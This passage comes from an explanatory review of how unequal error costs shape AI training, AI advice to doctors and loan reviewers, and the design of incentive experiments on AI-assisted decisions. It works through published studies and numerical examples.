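| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
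| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| All X-ray categories, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% | 0.9% |

Adjusting afterwards gave better probabilities than weighted training in every test, and in every test except infiltration, its worst run had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training. But the AI's decisions improved much less than its probabilities, and in two tests they did not improve. For cats, the value of its decisions rose only from 0.988 to 0.989, despite the 27% figure, because the AI was already very good at recognising them.

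The results for pneumonia also depend on few patients. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training images, so if it was equally common in the test set, that set had only about 55 cases. Repeating the training five times shows that the difference isn't due to luck in training, but doesn't show how much it would vary with other patients.

Developers still need to account for the cost of errors. An AI trained with equal weights, with its output left unadjusted, did worse at the chosen weights than the AI with weighted training.

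### Why weighting could make an AI learn less

Autor and colleagues explain their results with an economic model of incentives. Training rewards an AI for learning to tell cases apart and for choosing the right output given what it has learned. Weighting errors unequally gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning.

Suppose an AI gives a group of X-rays a 50% chance of showing a disease. By learning to recognise a new pattern, it could split them into two equal groups with chances of 30% and 70%. If the disease has 99 times the usual weight, the AI's output is 99% for the whole group before the split, and 98% and 99.6% for the two halves after it. The outputs barely change, so training hardly rewards the AI for learning the pattern. With two categories and weights that average 1, the paper's formulas give these rewards:

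| Weight on the disease | Reduction in loss from learning the pattern |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.082 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.053 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.003 |

A cost ratio of 4 preserves about two thirds of the reward, while a ratio of 99 removes nearly all of it. A bank with a cost ratio of 4 should therefore expect much less harm from weighted training than these experiments found.

The disadvantage should disappear if the AI can learn to classify every case perfectly, because it would have nothing left to learn under either method. The disadvantage could become an advantage if the early stages of learning are very easy. The AI would then quickly assign probabilities near zero to most cases, and in that range unequal weights can reward further learning more than equal weights do. For example, splitting a group with a 1% chance of disease into halves with chances of 0.2% and 1.8% reduces the loss by 0.0041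 with the 99-to-1 weights and by 0.0037 with equal weights.

The difference should also be smaller when there are only two possible answers. Earlier work by three of the same researchers, on whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, found effects that were statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. Loan approval is also a choice between two answers, so the paper gives a bank only a weak reason to avoid weighted training. A stronger reason is the risk that a reviewer will count the cost of errors again.

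The experiments don't establish that incentives are why weighted training did worse than adjusting the AI's output afterwards. Weighted training on pneumonia gives each of about 190 images 99 times the influence of any other image, so an oddity in one of them could distort what the AI learns. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because it would predict that the unadjusted output also beats weighted training. But the unadjusted output ignores the cost ratio, so it could do badly on their measure even if noise were the reason for weighted training's worse results.

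### An advisor for a simulated doctor

If an AI only advises, its developers also have to consider which advice people will accept. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed an advisor that takes this into account. It uses data on how often a particular expert is right and when she accepts advice that contradicts her, and it gives advice only when it predicts that the final decision will improve.

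The test used heart disease data and a simulated doctor. The penalty for missing the disease was three times the penalty for diagnosing it in a healthy patient. If sending a patient home counts as an approval, the cost ratio is 3, so the doctor should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 25%. The simulated doctor recognised the disease in 60% of younger patients who had it, but was right about 95% of other patients.

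The researchers assumed that the cost of a missed disease would also change how the doctor responded to advice. If the AI suggested a disease she had ruled out, they multiplied her usual chance of accepting the advice by 1.5, up to a maximum of 100%. If it suggested that a patient she had diagnosed was healthy, they multiplied the chance by 0.5. Theory predicts changes in these directions, but the researchers chose the numbers and did not observe any doctor behaving this way.

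With these assumptions, the AI tries almost exclusively to change negative diagnoses to positive ones. Suppose the doctor would normally accept half of the advice that contradicts her. Correcting a missed disease avoids a penalty of 3 and she accepts the advice 75% of the time, so the advice is worth 2.25 on average if the AI is certain. Correcting a needless diagnosis avoids a penalty of 1 and she accepts the advice 25% of the time, so it is worth 0.25. The doctor also rarely diagnoses disease in healthy patients, so there are few needless diagnoses to correct.

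In this test, the assumption about acceptance affected how much each piece of advice was worth, but not whether it was worth giving. The doctor could consider advice without penalty, so any advice that improved her decision on average was worthwhile, however rarely she accepted it. If considering advice carried a penalty of 0.1, the advisor should suggest a disease when its probability is above 28%, and suggest that a patient is healthy only when that probability is below 15%.

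The researchers compared this advisor with an ordinary one that had the same cost ratio but took no account of the doctor:

| Change from the doctor's decisions alone | Advisor fitted to the doctor | Ordinary advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed diseases | 70% fewer | 26% fewer |
| Needless diagnoses | 418% more | 350% more |
| All errors | 18% more | 41% more |
| Saving per patient, where a needless diagnosis costs 1 | 0.122 | 0.002 |

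The fitted advisor was useful even though it increased the total number of errors. When it contradicted the doctor, it was right only 35% of the time, but at this cost ratio, suggesting a disease is worthwhile even if the suggestion is wrong more often than not.

A real doctor might stop accepting advice that is wrong two times out of three. People in the alarm experiments became wary of machines with many false alarms, but the simulated doctor never learns from experience. The cost ratio also affects how she responds to advice but not how she makes her own diagnoses. A real doctor who worried about missing the disease would presumably diagnose it more often before seeing the AI's advice, so the AI would have fewer mistakes to correct.

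### Simpler scores for loan specialists

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested different ways of showing an AI's output by asking 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its score as a probability. The other three groups saw only whether the score was above or below a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the group.

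Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether they approved a loan that the borrower repaid or denied one that the borrower didn't. The two kinds of error therefore cost them the same, and the best cutoff for an AI deciding alone was 50%.

That cutoff worked best for the specialists too. They were 4 percentage points more accurate with it than with the full score, and 6 points more accurate than without the AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score. When offered a choice, over half of the participants preferred a simple signal or no AI to the full score.

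Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that when people misread the AI's full score, a simple signal helps them decide better, even though it gives them less information. Suppose the AI puts an applicant's risk at 45%, which is low enough to approve when both kinds of error carry the same penalty. A specialist who gives the score too little weight may reject the applicant because of something in the file. If she sees only that the risk is below 50%, she can't tell this applicant from one with a 10% risk, so she is more likely to approve.

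With a cost ratio of 4, the same signal could do harm. The reviewer should now approve the applicant with a 10% risk and reject the one with a 45% risk, but the signal for both is "below 50%". A cutoff of 20% would separate them. If the screen shows the cutoff, as it did in this experiment, she can also see what the signal means and has less reason to count the cost twice. But the experiment didn't vary the cost ratio, so it can't show whether people would use a 20% cutoff correctly.

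The best cutoff also depends on whether the reviewer knows anything that the AI doesn't. In this experiment, the specialists' judgement added nothing to the AI's score. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to the best possible use of the information, so even the most successful group remained about 6 points below what they could have achieved by simply following the AI. When the reviewer has information of her own, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the best cutoff can differ from the one that the AI would use alone. (Their neutral message is another way of simplifying a score.)

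### Deciding which cases a person sees

An organisation can also let the AI decide some cases by itself. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied this option in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants classified statements as true or false, and GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true.

In the first stage, the researchers measured how often people were right at each probability that the AI displayed. They used this curve to predict how well different arrangements would work, then tested five of them in a second stage:

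| Who decides | What people see |
|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI probability |
| People decide everything | One of three AI probabilities, like a traffic light |
| People decide everything | The full AI probability |
| The AI decides when it is confident, people decide the rest | No AI probability |
| The AI decides when it is confident, people decide the rest | The full AI probability |

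All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. According to the August 2026 version of the paper, the last arrangement was the best, but it was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth. The AI added most of its value by deciding the easy cases, because people who saw a confident prediction gave it too little weight and did worse than the AI would have done alone. In uncertain cases, people learned little from the AI's probability that they didn't already know. When people had to decide every case, they did better with the AI's probability than without it, and the three-level version worked about as well as the full one.

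Agarwal and colleagues judged each arrangement by the share of correct classifications, so calling a false statement true counted as much as calling a true one false. The arrangements differed in what people saw and which statements they judged, but errors were weighted the same way in all of them. Like the loan experiment's results, these don't show how people respond to unequal penalties.

They also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best arrangement would still leave some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

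A bank could adapt the method to errors with unequal costs, but it would have to measure false approvals and false rejections separately at each level of risk, because a single accuracy figure combines them. It would also have to repeat the measurements whenever it changed its reviewers' pay, since a new penalty could change how they decide.

Unequal costs would also change which cases the AI should decide. With a cost ratio of 4, automatically approving an applicant with a 10% risk has an expected cost of 0.4, while automatically rejecting one with a 90% risk has an expected cost of 0.1, although the AI is equally confident in both decisions. If the bank caps the expected cost of each automated decision at 0.1, the AI can reject applicants with a risk of 90% or more but approve only those with a risk of 2.5% or less.

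No reviewer sees these automated cases, so the bank has to build the cost ratio into the AI's cutoffs. For the remaining cases, it can show reviewers the unweighted risk and build the cost ratio into their pay. The same AI can serve both purposes if the bank trains it with equal weights and applies the costs afterwards.

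## How incentive experiments are designed and what they can show

Before a bank ties its reviewers' pay to the cost of their errors, it would want to know how they will respond. Few experiments on AI advice were designed to answer this, and the way researchers pay participants can make them look bolder or more cautious than they would be at work.

### How studies pay their participants

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions made with AI. All of them used crowdsourced participants, so the review leaves out experiments such as the one with Indian loan officers. The search ended in November 2023, before the online experiments on penalties described earlier came out.

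| What the paper reports | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Flat payment only | 36 |
| Flat payment and a bonus | 47 |
| Bonus only | 5 |
| Nothing about payment | 8 |

The review gives 41 for the first row, but it also counts 83 papers with a flat payment, 47 of them with a bonus as well, which leaves 36. (One paper is still unaccounted for.)

A participant on flat pay loses no money by being wrong. Most bonuses reward performance, usually measured by accuracy, so a false approval costs the participant the same as a false rejection. Kaur and colleagues write that some bonuses also carried a penalty, but don't say how many. Their example paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one, a general error penalty that leaves the participant 7 cents worse off for either kind of error than for a correct prediction.

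Only 12 of the papers discuss how payment might have affected their results. A few varied the payment deliberately, with mixed findings. In one, rewards affected over-reliance, while in another the amount at stake had no effect on trust. These two results are compatible, since a person can check an AI more carefully without trusting it less.

Kaur and colleagues propose a five-step framework in which researchers state what the payment is for, set the base pay, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of the pay, and consider how it may have affected the results. The bonus step covers its size, its type, the measure of performance and the rule for converting performance into money. Researchers record these choices and the reasons for them in a reporting template.

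Researchers tried a framework for designing incentives on a published trip-planning study and considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong. They decided against it because the study was meant to measure how people rely on AI, and the bonus would have encouraged the behaviour under study. The framework's template has no separate entry for the cost of each type of error, so a researcher could fill it in completely and readers still couldn't work out the cost ratio. A study of risk-taking should therefore report the whole payoff matrix.

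### What participants need to know

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues that an experiment can show people's decisions to be flawed only if a perfectly rational person, with only the information participants had, could work out the best decision. That person would need to know the possible decisions and outcomes, the payoffs, and enough about the cases and the AI to calculate probabilities.

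One of their examples is a choice about booking a flight that may be delayed, with these payoffs in dollars:

| | On time | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

If booking counts as approval, a false approval costs $1.80 and a false rejection costs $1.00. A participant therefore minimizes expected cost by rejecting when the chance that approval would be wrong is above about 36%. A participant who compared only the two fines would think the cost ratio was 2 and set this threshold at 33%.

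She also needs to know the chance of a delay, which she can't work out from the AI's accuracy alone. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a flight the AI predicts will be delayed has an 80% chance of delay, and she shouldn't book. If one flight in ten is delayed, the same prediction means a 31% chance, and she should. So a researcher who hasn't told her how common delays are can't call either choice a mistake.

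Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. The condition applied to 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Seven gave participants enough information in every condition and three in some conditions, which makes 10 of 39. Another 25 did not, and four reported too little to tell. Only seven clearly scored decisions by the same rule that determined participants' pay. (Hullman's and Kaur's samples both draw on the same earlier survey, so they overlap.)

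If researchers randomly assign a higher penalty for false approvals and approvals fall, they can conclude that the penalty caused the fall, even if nobody knew how common bad loans were. But without knowing that, they can't say whether approvals fell far enough.

Hullman and colleagues argue that even professionals need to be told such things, because an experiment that relies on their knowledge of the field also tests whether their expectations match the cases the researchers happened to choose. The Indian loan officers, for example, didn't know the mix of good and bad files in front of them. An officer who expected more bad loans than there were could have rejected too many while responding perfectly to her pay.

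### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Even with a well-defined task, you can't tell from a low score what went wrong. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a reviewer and the AI disagree about 100 loans. Following the AI would save the bank an average of 1 unit per loan on 60 of them and cost it an average of 1 unit per loan on the other 40. These amounts already include the cost ratio.

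| | Follows the AI on the 60 | Follows the AI on the 40 | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Reviewer A | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Reviewer B | 36 | 24 | 12 |

Reviewer A follows the AI 90 times, and nobody who followed it that often could save more than 30. Her whole shortfall of 30 is reliance loss. Reviewer B follows it 60 times, which is the right number, so her shortfall of 48 is all discrimination loss. To improve, B needs to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, and telling her to trust it more or to trust it less wouldn't help.

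Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment where people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but over-reliance accounted for very little of the shortfall, most of which was discrimination loss. The main estimate exaggerates what a perfect decision-maker could achieve, because it treats each answer in the data as knowable in advance. Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative estimate led to the same conclusions.

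The method needs an adjustment when penalties are unequal. Suppose the AI recommended approval in half of the 100 disagreements, and a reviewer followed 25 recommendations of each kind. After the bank raises the penalty for defaults, she follows 10 "approve" recommendations and 40 "reject" ones. Her overall reliance is still 50%. A researcher who kept scoring her by the old penalties would record any shortfall as discrimination loss, as if she had become worse at telling when the AI was right. The researcher therefore has to use the new payoffs and report reliance separately for the two kinds of recommendation.

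Neither kind of loss shows whether the reviewer misjudged the risk or misjudged what to do about it. Hullman and colleagues' list of possible errors comes closer to separating the two. A loan reviewer can start with the wrong idea of how common defaults are, misread the screen, give the advice the wrong weight, or estimate the risk correctly but make the wrong decision for her payoffs. Misunderstanding the task can cause any of these errors. A penalty should affect the decision step, and to observe that step researchers need to know how likely she thought a default was when she decided.

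### Asking people what they believe

In an experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people each looked at 160 photographs of faces and reported the chance that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. (The DGP in the title is the data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.)

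Half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was. It recognised 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. The last column below uses these rates to calculate where Bayes' rule would take someone whose own impression was independent of the AI's:

| First answer | AI's recommendation | Average revised answer | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
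| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

People who were unsure changed their answers too little in response to the AI, and people who seemed certain changed theirs too much. If the AI and the participants relied on the same features of a face, everyone should have moved less than the last column suggests, which makes the confident people's reaction even harder to justify. Some of them may have been less certain than they seemed, since the median first answer took four seconds and an answer like 2% is easy to abandon if it was given carelessly.

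A researcher who assumed that people always give AI advice a fixed fraction of its proper weight would therefore misjudge many of these participants' beliefs, and so misjudge their thresholds. It is safer to ask participants for their beliefs after they see the advice. Giving them the accuracy figures does not remove the need to ask, because participants who had the figures updated their beliefs in much the same way as those who didn't.

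The experiment imposed no penalties. Earlier researchers called the task "Bouncer", and a real bouncer who could lose his job for admitting a minor would turn away people he thought were probably over 21. But participants only reported probabilities, so the results show how to measure beliefs, not how people act on them.

### Payment choices that distort risk-taking

A researcher can create the same cost ratio with rewards, fines or both, but a loss-averse participant will not treat these alike. As explained earlier, loss aversion sharply lowers the threshold when good approvals earn money and bad ones lose it. With the flight payoffs, doubling the weight of losses moves the threshold only from 36% to 35%, because both errors involve a loss. Deducting the penalties for both errors from an initial sum cancels the effect, as long as participants regard that money as their own. The sum must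 also cover the worst result, or limited liability will encourage risk-taking.

Researchers also choose between paying for every case and drawing one at random. A participant who cares only about expected money should decide the same way under either method. Someone moderately risk-averse, with $10 in other pay, should not:

| Payment | Approval threshold |
|---|---|
| All 40 cases: earn 2.5 cents for a good loan, lose 10 cents for a bad one | Almost 20% |
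| One of 40 cases: earn $1 or lose $4 | 16% |
| One of 40 cases: earn $2 or lose $8 | 10% |

The first two schemes have the same expected value, but the second puts real money on a single decision. Drawing one case also stops participants from changing their behaviour as their winnings grow or shrink, but it makes each answer hardly seem to matter. Kovach and colleagues paid for one of each participant's 320 reported beliefs, with a possible bonus of $6, so no single answer could add more than 2 cents to expected pay.

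Bonuses for reaching a target are worse for measuring risk-taking. In one study that Kaur and colleagues quote, participants earned $5 if they were right more than 65% of the time. Suppose a loan reviewer gains 1 point for approving a good loan, loses 4 for approving a bad one, and earns a bonus for reaching a set total. If she is one point short with one file left, she should approve it however risky it is. If she has exactly enough points, she should reject it unless she is certain the borrower will repay. The probability of repayment she requires is therefore close to zero in the first case and close to 100% in the second, regardless of the 4-to-1 ratio of penalty to reward.

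Feedback helps people learn what a penalty means, and it moved the students in the recognition experiment much closer to the best criterion. But it also teaches people about the cases and the AI. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often quoted an accuracy figure from the AI's own tests and then showed participants cases on which it did better or worse. With feedback, participants can notice the discrepancy, and researchers can't tell which figure they used. When participants see outcomes only for approved loans, as happens at a bank, a heavier penalty for defaults also reduces what they learn about the AI, because they approve fewer loans. Researchers then can't attribute later differences to the penalty alone.

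If participants don't know how common bad cases are, they may treat the penalty as a clue. Someone who learns that a default costs four times as much as a lost customer may conclude that the researchers expect many defaults, and then reject more loans because she thinks they are riskier. Stating the base rate removes this ambiguity. But if the rate is a realistic 5%, a participant who judges 40 loan files will see two bad ones on average, far too few to measure her false approvals. Most experiments therefore make bad cases much more common than they are in practice, and participants have to set aside what they know about real lending.

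Comprehension checks show whether participants understood the payoffs. Only 5 of the 97 papers in Kaur and colleagues' review discuss how the researchers explained the payment. A good question is how much a participant would lose if she approved a loan that defaulted. Asking for the highest risk she should accept would give away the answer that researchers want to observe. Removing everyone who fails can also bias the comparison. Unequal penalties are harder to understand than equal ones, so more people would be removed from the groups with unequal penalties, and those who remained would be better with numbers than participants in the other groups. Explaining the payoffs again and keeping everyone is fairer.

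Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that people reported their beliefs less truthfully when they were told the details of a common rule for rewarding such reports. Citing this work, Kovach and colleagues told participants only that honest answers gave the best chance of a bonus, and offered the details afterwards. Participants should still see the payoffs for approving and rejecting beforehand, because these are simpler and people can't respond to a cost ratio they haven't seen.

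Experiments cannot ethically threaten participants with dismissal or a lawsuit. As the table of payments shows, doubling the stakes can lower a risk-averse person's threshold from 16% to 10% even if the cost ratio stays the same. Experiments that pay very small amounts will therefore tend to overstate how much risk a reviewer would take if a default could end her career. They also leave out shame, gossip and the manager's opinion. They are more useful for showing the direction of people's responses, and whether people respond differently to "approve" and "reject" advice.

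### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To isolate the effect of unequal penalties, researchers could randomly assign participants to one of three cost ratios, and to judge loans with or without AI advice. That makes six groups. Everyone starts with $10, correct decisions pay nothing, and errors cost the following:

| Cost ratio | False approval | False rejection | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
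| 1/4 | $0.50 | $2.00 | 80% |
| 1 | $1.25 | $1.25 | 50% |
| 4 | $2.00 | $0.50 | 20% |

The two charges always add up to $2.50, so their ratio changes without penalties rising overall. At the end, the researchers draw one answer at random and base payment on that answer alone. Nobody can lose more than $2, and moderate risk aversion would lower the 20% threshold only to about 19%.

All participants learn that half of the applicants defaulted. Those with the AI also learn that it recommends rejection for 80% of the applicants who defaulted and 20% of those who repaid. The AI should use information that isn't in the files participants see, so that they don't count the same evidence twice. Nobody sees outcomes until the end.

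For each file, the participant estimates the risk of default, sees the AI's recommendation, estimates the risk again and then decides. Participants without the AI are prompted to look at the file again, because a second look might change their minds even without advice. Estimating the risk might make people more careful, so some participants in each group should only make decisions. The answer drawn for payment is either a decision or a risk estimate, so participants can't use one to hedge against the other.

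Suppose participants have a sensitivity of 1 without the AI, use Bayes' rule correctly and care only about expected money. They would then behave as follows:

| Cost ratio | Approve, without AI | Approve, with AI | Follow "approve" | Follow "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 89% | 69% | Over 99% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 94% | 94% |
| 4 | 11% | 31% | 61% | Over 99% |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 4 reduces approvals by 39 percentage points without the AI but only 19 with it. These participants respond perfectly to the penalty in both cases. The drop is smaller with the AI because better information leaves fewer loans in the range where the penalty changes the decision. A smaller drop therefore doesn't by itself show that AI advice makes people less responsive to penalties.

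Overall agreement with the AI would be equally misleading. It is 81% at ratios of both 1/4 and 4, even though the group at 1/4 mainly overrides "reject" recommendations and the group at 4 mainly overrides "approve" ones.

### Telling the explanations apart

Real participants will differ from these predictions, and their reported beliefs help explain why. The "switching point" below is the reported risk at which a participant becomes more likely to reject than approve.

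| Explanation | Reported risk | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty changes the threshold | Same at every cost ratio | Falls as the ratio rises |
| The penalty makes applicants seem riskier | Rises with the ratio | Same at every ratio |
| People distrust the AI | Moves too little after either recommendation | Same with and without the AI |
| People dislike overriding the AI | Follows the evidence | Higher after "approve" than after "reject" |
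| The AI draws attention to defaults | Follows the evidence | Lower with the AI than without it |

Several of these could be true at once. Distrust of the AI would make people follow both recommendations less often, and reluctance to override it would make them follow both more often, so the two effects could cancel out in the decisions but still appear in the beliefs. Effort needs its own measure, such as reading time together with how well the first reports separate good applicants from bad. It may differ between groups even though the charges add up to the same amount. A participant who ignores the files loses an average of 62.5 cents on the decision drawn for payment if both errors cost the same, but only 25 cents at a ratio of 4 if she rejects everyone, so she has less to gain from reading at the higher ratio.

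Reported beliefs are also imprecise. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people gave both a probability of rearrest and a yes-or-no prediction, and the two didn't match consistently. This imprecision can look like reluctance to override the AI. Applicants whom the AI recommends approving are mostly safe, so a participant who reports a 30% risk for one of them has probably overstated her actual belief. She is then more likely to approve him than an applicant with the same reported risk whom the AI recommends rejecting. To rule this out, researchers could add cases in which participants are told the risk, already adjusted for the AI's recommendation. If people still approve more often when the AI recommends approval, at the same stated risk, misreported beliefs can't be the reason.

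The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described so far. Suppose the share of "approve" recommendations that people follow varies between participants with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Researchers would then need about 63 people per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two cost ratios. To test whether the AI changes how strongly people respond to penalties, they have to compare two differences, such as the shift in the switching point with the AI and the shift without it. If the switching point varies as much between people and the effect is also 10 points, they need about 126 people per group, or 756 in all. An effect of 5 points would require about 3,000 in all.
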